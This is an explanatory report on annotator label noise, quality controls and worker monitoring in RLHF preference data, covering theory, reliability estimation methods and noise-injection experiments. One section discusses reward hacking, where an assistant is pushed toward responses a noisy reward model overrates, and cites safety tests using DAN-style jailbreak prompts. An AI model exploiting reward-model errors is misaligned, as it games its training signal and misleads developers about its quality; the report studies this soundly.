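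Suppose a reviewer recognises 80% of AI-assisted submissions and wrongly suspects 2% of the others. About 4% of the reviewer's suspicions are false if 40% of submissions involve AI, but about 71% are false if only 1% do. Looking for a pattern across many of a person's submissions should reduce this risk, unless that person's own writing style resembles AI.

The document also told reviewers not to explain why they suspected someone, since that would make AI use easier to hide. The concern is reasonable, but the rule prevents an innocent person from answering the accusation. A vendor could keep secret the signs its reviewers look for and still measure how often they accuse people wrongly. It could add work that people wrote under supervision to the reviewers' queue and count how often they call it AI.

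Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies and sometimes chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating responses. Someone who always picks the worse response would pass every hidden duplicate but fail almost every gold item. Someone who does this on one pair in ten would get about 90% of clear gold items right. An annotator who guesses on one pair in five would get the same score, and a short test would be just as unlikely to catch either of them.

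### Monitoring on Outlier

On 27 October 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria over its Outlier platform. In its announcement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb puts the number of freelancers on Outlier at more than 900,000 and alleges that the platform violates European data protection law through invasive tracking and compulsory biometric checks. The French complaint also alleges that an analytics tool logged workers' cursor activity and keyboard input, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

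Scale replied the next day that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate", and that it disclosed its data practices and required workers' consent. It said it used its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. As of early November, no regulator had found wrongdoing. People trade verified accounts, so Scale has a reason to check identities, but that doesn't establish whether these checks, or the trackers, are lawful.

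Some projects also use a separate screen-monitoring tool. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, describes Scale's notice about it, dated 19 August 2026. The tool captures the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. Workers can refuse it, but then can't do paid sessions on projects that require it. Automated detections can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture.

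Such a tool could be quite good at catching repeated use of a chatbot on the same computer. If the chatbot is visible for 20 seconds each time, one capture a minute has about a one-in-three chance of catching a single use and a 98% chance of catching at least one of ten. The tool would miss a chatbot used on a phone. It could also flag honest work as cheating, since an annotator who checks a date on a search engine may have an AI-written summary on the screen. If annotators stop looking things up for fear of being flagged, they will miss more factual errors.

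Screenshots also can't show whether an annotator has read the two responses, because they look the same whether the annotator spends three minutes studying the pair or leaves the room for that time.

### Accounts closed without explanation

In the petition *Stop Outlier AI Scale AI from withholding earned wages from contractors*, workers allege that Outlier closed hundreds of contractors' accounts and kept their earnings, with no warning, explanation or chance to appeal. They say these contractors had followed the guidelines. A petition can't establish that they did, and some of the closures may have been justified. Earlier, when the press asked about a former worker's lawsuit, a Scale spokesperson said the company takes feedback seriously and has clear processes for complaints (*Scale AI under fire in suit filed by former worker*).

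Even a small false-alarm rate affects many people on a platform this large. A check that wrongly flagged 0.5% of 900,000 people would flag 4,500. Annotators who are dismissed without an explanation can't point out that a gold item had the wrong answer or that the software misread a screenshot, so the same error can lead to more wrongful dismissals.

Mistaken dismissals can also bias the labels. If slow readers exceed the time limit most often, dismissing them leaves a larger share of annotators who skim. A vendor could check for this by having experts label a sample of pairs blind and comparing their labels with those already given by the dismissed and remaining annotators.

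## What label errors and repeated labels do to a reward model, in theory

Statistical theory can predict how bad labels affect a reward model if the errors follow a known pattern. Random errors generally slow the model's learning, while errors that are biased in one direction change the preferences it learns.

### Random flips

Suppose a share p of careful annotators would choose response A over response B, and random slips then flip each label with probability ε (epsilon), the noise rate. A label ends up favouring A if the annotator meant A and didn't slip, or meant B and did:

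P(label favours A) = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × p

If 90% of careful annotators prefer A and the noise rate is 20%, A gets 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 74%, of the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 90% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 2.2, and a 74% preference to about 1.05. The flips roughly halve the difference, but A still scores higher. Any noise rate below 50% preserves the order of every pair.

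Flipped labels shrink large score differences more than small ones. When 20% of labels are flipped, a 60% preference keeps about three fifths of its score difference, and even a unanimous preference can't produce a difference above 1.39. The reward model therefore underestimates the gap between a clearly better response and a worse one. This hardly matters in best-of-N sampling, where only the order of the scores counts.

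A developer who knows the noise rate can correct for the compression. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) does this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It proposes a penalty that removes the average effect of random flips. A standard correction of this type is:

corrected penalty = [(1 − ε) × penalty for the recorded label − ε × penalty for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

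At 20% noise, the two penalties get weights of 1.33 and −0.33, and the average over many labels equals the penalty on clean ones. At 40% noise, the weights are 3 and −2, so a few labels flipped by chance can change the scores a lot. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) warns that such weights become unstable when annotators are close to guessing. The correction restores the size of the scores but can't recover the information lost to flipped labels.

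### How much extra data noise costs

More data can make up for that lost information. In the example, A's share of the labels drops from 40 points above an even split to 24 points above it, which is 0.6 times as far. Chance variation in the share falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs (1/0.6)², or 2.8, times as many labels to see the preference as clearly. In general, the data needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)²:

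| Noise rate | Data needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

Khetan and colleagues derived a bound with the same factor for classifiers. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a similar result for DPO and related methods. The error on new pairs stays close to zero as long as the noise rate is below a limit, which approaches 50% as the dataset grows. The limit is lower when preferences are harder to tell apart. The proof assumes unusually tidy data, in which prompts form two clusters with opposite preferred answers, so accuracy on real datasets probably declines more gradually as noise increases.

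Label noise affects close pairs first. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) explains that an error in the estimated scores reverses the order of two responses only if it is larger than the true gap between them. The amount of data needed depends partly on how well the comparisons connect the responses. If annotators never compare short answers directly with long ones, the reward model has to infer their order from chains of other comparisons, and errors can build up along each chain.

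It is hard to know which row of the table applies to a real dataset. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that are unlikely under a trained model's predictions. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and 48% in SHP, a dataset based on Reddit votes. Im and Li cite work that puts the noise in Anthropic's data above 25%. If all of these errors were random flips, Anthropic would need 4 times as much data as it would with clean labels at a noise rate of 25%, and about 20 times as much at 39%. But programs like Cleanlab also flag labels from people with unusual tastes, so neither figure is a pure noise rate.

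### Systematic errors

More data doesn't correct a bias that annotators share. Suppose they judge every pair as if the longer response had an extra point on the reward model's scale. If the longer response in a pair is actually worse by 0.5, they see it as better by 0.5, so 62% of them choose it, and a reward model trained on their labels learns to score it 0.5 higher.

With 25 labels on pairs like this one, the shorter response would win a majority by chance about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time with 101 labels. A larger dataset therefore makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order.

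Higher agreement can make the error larger as well as more certain. If a calibration session doubled the annotators' length bonus to 2 points, 82% of them would choose the longer response. Agreement between two annotators on this pair would rise from 53% to 70%, and the reward model would score the longer response 1.5 points higher than the shorter one, instead of 0.5.

Random label flips weaken the effects of both the length bonus and real differences in quality. A control that removes only these flips, such as an attention check, therefore lets the reward model learn both effects from less data, but does little to change how heavily length counts compared with quality.

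### High agreement with harmful errors

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, used a simulation to compare random and systematic errors. They generated 3,000 items, each with a feature and one of five true labels, and then corrupted the labels. In some versions the simulated annotators made random mistakes, and in others they overused one label. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the labels from 2,000 corrupted examples and tested it on the other 1,000 items, first against the corrupted labels, as a real project would have to, and then against the true ones.

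They repeated this with 200 levels of error, covering kappas from 0 to 1, and eight strengths of the link between feature and label. When the mistakes were random, the network's predictions matched the true labels better than the corrupted ones. Even at very low kappas, the mistakes could have little effect on what the network learned because they had no pattern. A project that tested such a model only against its annotators' labels would underestimate the model's accuracy.

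When the annotators overused a label, the network learned to overuse it too, and the test counted some of these mistakes as correct. Below a certain kappa, measured accuracy was therefore higher than true accuracy:

| Link between feature and label | Kappa below which the test overstated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Very strong | About 0.55 |
| Moderate or strong | In the range many researchers tolerate (0.67 to 0.8) |
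| Weak | Could be above 0.8 |

The usual threshold of 0.8 comes from the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote in 1980 about correlations between hand-coded variables. Even for that purpose, he required the disagreement to be random. Reidsma and Carletta conclude that no single threshold can show whether data is fit for training a model.

The simulation used five labels and one simple feature, so its exact kappas don't apply to preference pairs. The danger may be greater for preference data because a length bias shared by annotators can raise kappa, whereas stronger overuse of a label in the simulation lowered it, which gave some warning.

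Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns in disagreements by taking only the items on which two annotators differ and testing whether their labels are related. This test is useless when annotators simply choose between two responses, because whenever one chose A the other must have chosen B. A project could instead count how often each annotator chose the longer response. If two annotators disagree on 200 pairs and one chose the longer response in 130, chance is a very unlikely explanation, since it would give 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. But this count wouldn't reveal a bias that is equally strong in both annotators.

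### Errors on difficult pairs

Annotators make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, and the effect on the reward model depends on what makes those pairs difficult. A pair may be difficult because the two responses are close in quality. Im and Li model this by dividing every score difference by a constant before the annotator chooses. If the constant is 2, a difference of 2.2 becomes 1.1, and the chance that the annotator chooses the better response falls from 90% to 75%. For a difference of 0.4, the chance falls from 60% to 55%. Dividing by a constant preserves the order and relative sizes of the differences. The developer needs more data, but the reward model is most likely to misorder responses that are close in quality, where a mistake matters least.

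A pair can also be difficult because annotators lack the knowledge to judge it. Suppose that in 10% of pairs, one response is polished but contains a false claim that only 30% of annotators notice. The other 70% choose that response. On the remaining pairs, only 5% of labels are wrong. The average noise rate is only 11.5%, but on the difficult pairs most of the labels train the reward model to prefer polish to accuracy.

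Correcting for random flips would make this worse. With the noise rate set to 11.5%, the correction raises the estimated support for the polished response from 70% to 76%, which moves the scores further in the wrong direction. Pan and colleagues point out that most earlier methods for noisy labels assume a roughly uniform error rate, whereas complex or ambiguous prompts have more errors. Their analysis splits the expected penalty on each item into a part from correct labels and a part from wrong ones. On items where wrong labels are common enough, they determine what the model learns, even if the average noise rate is low.

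Annotators' grades can help identify close pairs. One method treats "significantly better" as a 95% preference and the weakest grade as 65%, which correspond to score differences of 2.9 and 0.6. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that developers choose such percentages by hand, and propose learning from the data how large a score difference separates one grade from the next. But grades don't help when annotators miss a false claim in a polished response, because the annotators may confidently grade that response as much better.

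### More pairs or more labels per pair

A developer with a fixed budget can buy one label each for many pairs or several labels each for fewer pairs. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time and make errors independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), but the budget covers only a third as many pairs.

The 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule can be used to compare labeling three pairs once each with labeling one pair three times. If labels with error rate ε require 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, each is worth (1 − 2ε)² of a perfect label, or (2 × accuracy − 1)². A label with 70% accuracy is worth 0.16, so three of them on separate pairs are worth 0.48. The majority vote of three such labels on one pair has 78.4% accuracy and is worth 0.32.

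| Each annotator is right | Value of three separate pairs | Value of one pair labelled three times | Cost of preparing a pair at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.7 labels |
| 70% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.0 labels |
| 80% | 1.08 | 0.63 | 1.7 labels |
| 90% | 1.92 | 0.89 | 4.1 labels |

If new pairs cost nothing, separate pairs are worth more than repeated labels in every row. A majority vote also discards information because it treats a unanimous verdict the same as a two-to-one split, which is less reliable. Giving unanimous pairs more weight in training would raise the value of the repeated labels from 0.32 to about 0.37 at 70% accuracy, still below the 0.48 for separate pairs.

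In practice, repeated labels may help even less, because annotators tend to make mistakes on the same pairs. On OpenAI's summaries, taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If the annotators' errors had been independent, agreement would have risen to about 81%. OpenAI's decision to collect one label for most pairs therefore looks sound.

Theory supports collecting one label per item only when annotators are accurate enough. Khetan and colleagues calculate that it is the best use of a fixed budget if annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. This threshold comes from an upper bound on the model's error, so lower accuracy may be enough. In their experiments with image classifiers, single labels worked best even when four out of five simulated workers were guessing, as long as the training method also estimated each worker's reliability.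 The same was true for real labels on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs.

### When repeated labels are worth buying

Collecting repeated labels becomes worthwhile when pairs are expensive enough, and the last column of the table gives the threshold. At 70% accuracy, three labels per pair become better value once preparing a new pair costs about as much as one label. Prompts from a chat log cost very little, but a prompt written by a doctor can cost far more than a label.

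Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, compared repeated labels with single labels, using simulated labellers on 12 small classification datasets. Each new item cost three times as much as a label, and labellers were right only 60% of the time. Taking the majority vote of five labels per item gave better models than single labels on 11 of the datasets and tied on the other. Keeping the split between the labels worked at least as well as taking the majority vote.

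When labellers are very inaccurate, relabelling existing examples can be better than adding new ones, even if new items are free. On one dataset, relabelling helped more when labellers were right 60% of the time and the model already had 100 examples. With 80% accuracy and only 50 examples, adding new ones helped more. Sheng and colleagues explain that the choice depends on how much the model still gains from new examples, which the simple calculation ignores. A reward model that can memorise individual labels may also benefit more from clean labels than the calculation implies.

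Test sets need repeated labels for a different reason. If a reward model is right on 90% of pairs but only 70% of the test labels are right, its measured accuracy will be about 66% (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). A larger test set would only make the 66% more precise. Collecting several labels per pair would bring the measured accuracy closer to 90% and show which pairs people disagree on.

A project can also relabel only some pairs. Sheng and colleagues found that buying more labels wherever the existing ones conflict eventually did worse than relabelling every item in turn. Most of the new labels went to a few items whose labels never settled, and none went to items on which the first labels agreed by accident. When labellers are right 60% of the time, three matching labels are wrong 23% of the time. A rule that combined the uncertainty left by the labels with the uncertainty of a trained model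 did better, with an average accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 73.7% for relabelling in turn. For preference pairs, any such rule also needs a limit on labels per pair, because more labels won't settle a disagreement about taste.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Repeated labels also make it possible to estimate how reliable each annotator is. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for medical records, where several observers may record the same facts about a patient and nobody knows for certain who is right. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between two estimates until they stop changing. For preference pairs it works like this:

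1. Take the majority vote on each pair as a provisional answer.
2. Count how often each annotator matches the provisional answers. This gives an estimated accuracy for each person.
3. Recalculate the answer to each pair, giving more weight to annotators with higher estimated accuracy.
4. Return to step 2 with the new answers, and repeat until the estimates settle.

Suppose the estimated accuracies of three annotators are 90%, 60% and 60%. The first chooses A, and the other two choose B. If A is better, the chance of these three labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the labels were seen, the probability that A is better is now 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, although A lost the vote. In the next round, the first annotator's label counts as 0.8 of a match, and each of the other two labels counts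 as 0.2.

The full method estimates each annotator's error rate separately for pairs where the left response is better and pairs where the right one is. This exposes an annotator who always clicks left. That person is right whenever the left response is better and wrong whenever the right one is, so their labels carry no information and the method gives them no weight.

The method needs overlap between annotators. If each pair has one label, that label is also the majority vote, and every annotator appears perfect. Khetan and colleagues instead train a model on all the labels and use its predictions as provisional answers. They then reweight each annotator by how well their labels match those predictions, and retrain the model. With one label per image and simulated workers, this performed almost as well as a version given every worker's true reliability. The gain over a majority vote was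 smaller on real data. With nine labels per image on MS-COCO, majority voting scored 0.433, Dawid and Skene's method 0.447 and the model-based version 0.451, compared with 0.512 for training on the official answers.

For preference pairs, the model would be the reward model, so annotators who agreed with it would get more weight. That could reinforce the reward model's biases, just as using a reward model to choose gold items can.

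### Crowd-BT

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, built annotator reliability into the Bradley-Terry formula. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives each annotator a reliability r, the chance that the person's label matches the true preference:

P(annotator chooses A) = r × P(A beats B) + (1 − r) × P(B beats A)

This is the formula for random flips with a separate noise rate, 1 − r, for each annotator. At r = 1 it reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. At r = 0.5 the probability is always 50%, so the annotator's labels have no effect on the scores. At r = 0 the annotator always chooses the worse response, and Crowd-BT reverses each label.

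Crowd-BT usually starts by assuming that every annotator is perfectly reliable and fits the scores. It then holds the scores fixed and finds the reliability r that makes each annotator's labels most probable. It refits the scores with these reliabilities and repeats both steps until neither the scores nor the reliabilities change. When two responses have equal scores, a label from an annotator with r = 0.9 moves the scores 80% as strongly as a label from a perfect annotator, and one from an annotator with r = 0.6 moves them 20% as strongly. A label from an annotator with r = 0.2 moves them 60% as strongly in the opposite direction.

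The procedure can settle on a poor solution if it starts badly. When many annotators may be guessing, Chen and colleagues suggest using gold items to set the starting reliabilities or, if no expert is available to write these, pairs that more than ten people have judged with at least 90% agreement. They also use the reliabilities to decide which pair to label next and whom to ask. This method reached 90% of the best accuracy at 3% of the full labelling cost.

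Those savings depend on repeated comparisons among a fixed set of items, such as documents that people rank by reading difficulty. In RLHF, most pairs have their own prompt and two new responses, so there is little overlap from which to estimate a separate score for each response. A developer would have to use a reward model's scores instead, which carries the same risk of favouring annotators who share the model's bias.

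### How a minority taste can look like incompetence

Dawid and Skene's method and Crowd-BT both assume that each pair has one true order for everybody. Suppose ten annotators judge a dataset in which 60% of pairs have a clear winner and 40% depend on taste. Seven prefer long answers and three prefer short ones. All ten are equally careful, each entering the wrong label 5% of the time.

The majority vote nearly always favours the long answer on matters of taste. Each of the seven annotators therefore appears to be right on 95% of pairs, and each of the three on 59% (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5%). Dawid and Skene's method weights each vote in proportion to ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), which is 2.94 at 95% and 0.36 at 59%. The three annotators cast 30% of the votes but have about 5% of the total weight.

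If every pair in the dataset depended on taste, Crowd-BT would estimate a reliability near 0 for the three annotators and reverse their labels. It would then count a careful choice of a short answer as evidence for the long one. Reversing labels makes sense for an annotator who misread the instructions and marks the worse response every time, but nobody can tell that annotator from one with the opposite taste by the labels alone.

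A safer approach is to estimate reliability only from gold items whose answer is certain, and to apply the resulting weights to all items. In the example, all ten annotators would then get the same weight. This assumes that annotators are about as careful on matters of taste as on matters of fact.

### Whether to remove weak annotators

The value of a label can also help in deciding when to dismiss an annotator. An annotator who judges carefully 80% of the time and guesses at random otherwise has a noise rate of 10% on clear pairs, so each of their labels is still worth 0.64 of a perfect one.

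Suppose 80 annotators judge carefully 95% of the time and 20 do so 80% of the time, and each has labelled one pair. Together, their labels carry about as much information as 85 perfect ones. Deleting the weaker group's labels reduces that to about 72, so the reward model loses 15% of its information. If the vendor can replace them with 20 labels from the better group, the total rises to about 90. The loss from deletion may explain why OpenAI saw no benefit from leaving out annotators with poor agreement rates after it had screened and trained everyone.

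Deleting labels makes more sense if the weaker group mostly guesses. An annotator who judges carefully only 20% of the time produces labels worth 0.04 each, and mixing them with good labels weakens the whole set. All of this assumes random errors. An annotator with a strong systematic bias can do more harm than one who guesses, and deleting the biased annotator's labels may help even when that annotator agrees well with colleagues.

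### Estimating attentiveness among users

*Users as Annotators* applies the same kind of estimation to chatbot users who choose between answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Cai and Li give each user an attentiveness η, as in the careful-or-guessing model, and relate it to the share of attentive choices that go to the stronger model:

P(user picks the stronger model) = 0.5 + η × (stronger model's share − 0.5)

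Their EM procedure begins with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users. It calculates how well each user's choices fit each level of attentiveness, updates the guess, and repeats. Suppose 80% of users are attentive (η = 0.98), 20% are casual (η = 0.2), and attentive choices favour the stronger model 74% of the time. A user who picks the stronger model 32 times out of 50 fits the casual description slightly better. But there are four times as many attentive users, so this one is still about 76% likely to be attentive.

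The formula can't separate attention from preference. A user who always pays attention and prefers the stronger model 60% of the time makes the same choices, on average, as one who would always prefer it but pays attention only 20% of the time. Cai and Li therefore assume that all attentive users prefer the stronger model equally often. They suggest estimating that rate from a few dozen pairs labelled by experts, and grouping users by topic where the assumption fails.

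They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 choices each. A Skywork reward model made the careful choices, and the casual ones were random. They trained an assistant with DPO on all the labels, or only on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, and counted how often its answers beat those of the untrained model:

| Attentive preference for the first model | All labels | After filtering | Filtering by true attentiveness |
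|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% (same model twice) | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The filter worked only when the models differed, because when the models are equal, attentive and casual users both pick each one half the time. The best cut-off removed a larger share when more of the users were casual.

In these simulations, every attentive user's preferences came from the same reward model, so the filter could not misclassify a user with unusual tastes as inattentive, as it could with real users.

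## Experiments that add label noise or remove suspect labels

Some researchers have tested the theory by flipping labels on purpose and measuring the effect on the trained model. Others take a public dataset, let a program delete or reverse the labels it flags as suspect, and retrain. Both kinds of experiment measure how much cleaner labels improve the model, but they don't change how annotators work, so a vendor still has to find out whether its own controls remove the same errors.

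### Flipping labels at random

An experimenter can flip a known share of labels only if the correct labels are known. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used large reward models in place of annotators and treated their scores as the truth. They trained one reward model on OpenAI's Reddit summaries and another on Anthropic's helpfulness conversations. A smaller language model, with 770 million parameters, generated eight responses to each prompt, which made four pairs. The researchers labelled the pairs by score, corrupted some of the labels, and trained the small model on them with DPO. They then counted how often its responses outscored those it had generated before this training.

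They corrupted the labels in three ways:

- flipping every label with the same probability
- choosing between the responses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that close pairs got the wrong label most often
- adding a random error to each response's score before comparing the two, which also affects close pairs most

Ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, it made the model worse than it was before training. The steep drop fits the theory, in which the amount of data needed grows much faster at high noise rates.

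All three kinds of noise did about the same harm when added at the same rate, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate matters more than the type. But none of the three favours a particular feature, such as length, so the experiment does not test the effect of biases that annotators share.

### What random flips do to a reward model

Reward models appear to tolerate random label flips well when they are judged only by accuracy. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Shen, Sharma and Qin as evidence that they withstand flip rates of up to 30% or 40%. Wu's own experiment used Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs and two language models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and repeated each run with several random seeds. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. A control that cuts random errors from 4.0% to 3.7%, as a short gold-item test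 did in an earlier example, would make no visible difference to accuracy.

Accuracy understates the damage, however, because errors in the test labels shrink the measured drop and because many changes cancel out. The reward model trained with 10% of labels flipped ordered about 11% of the test pairs differently from the one trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points, so roughly 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably also appear between two models trained on the same labels with different seeds.

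The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved with about 16% of labels flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The flip formula predicts that the gap halves between 15% and 25%, depending on how clear the pairs are. Much of the shrinkage is therefore harmless compression, which leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

More worryingly, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of labels were flipped. In the simple theory, random flips weaken the effects of length and quality alike. But length is easy to learn, and a reward model may still pick it up from labels that are too noisy for it to learn subtler differences. If so, a quality control that removes only careless clicks could also make the reward model a little less dependent on length.

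Afsharrad and colleagues ran a similar test on HelpSteer2's graded preferences, replacing some labels with a random grade from −3 to 3. Three of the seven grades favour the wrong response, so replacing a quarter of the labels reverses only about 11% of all labels.

| Labels replaced | Labels reversed, roughly | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4 | 65.5 |
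| 50% | 21% | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2 | 45.2 |

In another version they moved labels one grade up or down, again at random. Even when they moved every label, the reward model scored 84.6 on RewardBench, which suggests that exact grades matter little. A move of one grade can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. Up and down were equally likely, so the result doesn't show what a shared bias would do, although they call the shift systematic. The four runs with shifted labels scored between 80.8 and 84.6 in no clear order, so a difference of about 4 points, such as the drop from replacing a quarter of the labels, may be ordinary variation between runs.

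### Can an assistant exploit the noise?

Training pushes an assistant towards responses that score well, including those the reward model overrates. When the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, researchers call it reward hacking or over-optimisation. Noisy labels could make this happen sooner, because the reward model's scores would contain more errors to exploit.

Wu looked for this with best-of-N sampling. A language model generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each noisy reward model selected the response it scored highest from samples of 1 to 64. The reward model trained on unflipped labels then scored the selected responses. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less selection improved these scores. At 50% flips, selection was no better than choosing at random, even though the noisy model's own score for the selected response still rose with sample size.

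That rise proves little, because the highest of 64 scores will usually beat the highest of 4 even if the scores are random. The experiment does show that label noise reduces the benefit of picking the highest-scoring response. But judged quality stayed flat when half the labels were flipped, so the experiment is not evidence that optimisation made the responses worse. The judge had also learned from Anthropic's labels, so if those labels favoured confident answers with broken links, the judge would count such answers as good.

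Pan and colleagues went on to train assistants by reinforcement learning on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared an ordinary reward model with one trained by their own method, which leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar responses. An AI judge then rated how often the assistants responded safely to harmful requests:

| Assistant and test | Ordinary reward model | Reward model trained to resist noise |
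|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FFT | 21.7% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DAN | 65.8% | 68.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, HarmBench | 95.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, FFT | 78.4% | 82.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, DAN | 78.2% | 79.5% |

The gains are all in the same direction, which is some evidence that handling doubtful labels better also improves the assistant. But the researchers stopped training after 20 steps to prevent over-optimisation, so the test can't show whether label noise would have made it start sooner in a longer run.

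### Flips that follow a pattern

Most experimenters flip labels uniformly at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls this a standard protocol, meant to represent annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Random flips imitate careless clicks fairly well but subjective labels poorly, because an annotator who likes short answers consistently disagrees with the majority on particular pairs.

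In a few recent experiments, the flipped labels follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels in Anthropic's data so that the corrupted labels favoured shorter responses. It compared several training methods, including Dr. DPO, which is designed to allow for noisy labels. At flip rates of 20% or more, Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO, which makes no such allowance. A correction for label noise can therefore make results worse when the errors don't follow the pattern it assumes.

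*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates label flips that depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference. These flips did no more harm than random ones when the feature's values were spread symmetrically, but they pulled the learned preference away from the true one when the values were skewed, with a few far above the rest. The paper's proposed method reduced this error only from 0.591 to 0.566. At a 40% flip rate, no method recovered the true preference.

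Wu also reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the closest pairs almost eliminated the reward model's score gap and changed which response it scored higher in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the clearest pairs were reversed. Gao and colleagues had found no extra harm from errors on close pairs. The results may differ because Wu reversed every close pair, whereas an annotator who can't tell two responses apart is still right half the time. Annotators would get every close pair wrong only if they shared a bias or followed an answer key with the same bias.

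Software can also produce wrong labels. Wu recalls a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found it months after release by inspecting the data by hand.

Asking annotators for reasons may not expose such a fault, because a plausible written reason is weak evidence that the software recorded the right label. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people on Prolific compared pairs of responses and explained some of their choices. On four of the 20 pairs, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. They noticed only 9% of these swaps, and some praised the response they had rejected. The swaps were harder to spot because the page didn't show the two responses side by side.

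### How many public labels are wrong?

Estimates of how many labels in public datasets are wrong vary widely, even for the same dataset. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) claims that over 25% of Anthropic's labels are unreliable. The study used eight high-ranking reward models to pick the better response in each pair. None of the eight matched the recorded label on 7.1% of pairs, one to three matched it on a further 18.7%, and all eight matched it on only 37%.

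The 39% estimate from Pan and colleagues is a different kind of figure because it apparently comes from judging each response separately as "chosen" or "rejected". Cleanlab, the program they used, examined 321,600 items, exactly twice the number of training pairs. If both responses to a question are good, one must still be labeled "rejected", and a program that checks that response alone may well flag the label even when the preference is correct.

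UltraFeedback shows a similar gap. Cleanlab flagged 6.1% of the dataset's items, but *PLC-DPO* (2026) compared the labels on 8,000 of its pairs with a reward model's preferences and found disagreement on 22.9%.

| Data | Test | Share in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, pairs | None of eight reward models supports the label | 7.1% |
| Anthropic, pairs | At most three of the eight support it | 25.8% |
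| Anthropic, separate responses | Cleanlab flags the item | 39.0% |
| Anthropic, selected pairs | Wu's participants choose the other response | 43.9% |
| UltraFeedback, separate ratings | Cleanlab flags the item | 6.1% |
| UltraFeedback, pairs | One reward model prefers the other response | 22.9% |

A reward model can disagree with many labels even when none of them is a mistake, so none of these figures is a noise rate. Suppose annotators make no mistakes, each pair gets one label, and annotators split 60 to 40 on half the pairs and 95 to 5 on the other half. A perfect reward model, which always favours the more popular response, would disagree with 40% of the labels on the close pairs and 5% on the clear ones, or 22.5% of the dataset.

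When a reward model disagrees with a human label, the model may be wrong. Several models trained on similar data may share the same mistake, so if they all disagree with a label, that is stronger evidence of a labeling error than one model's disagreement, but it is not proof.

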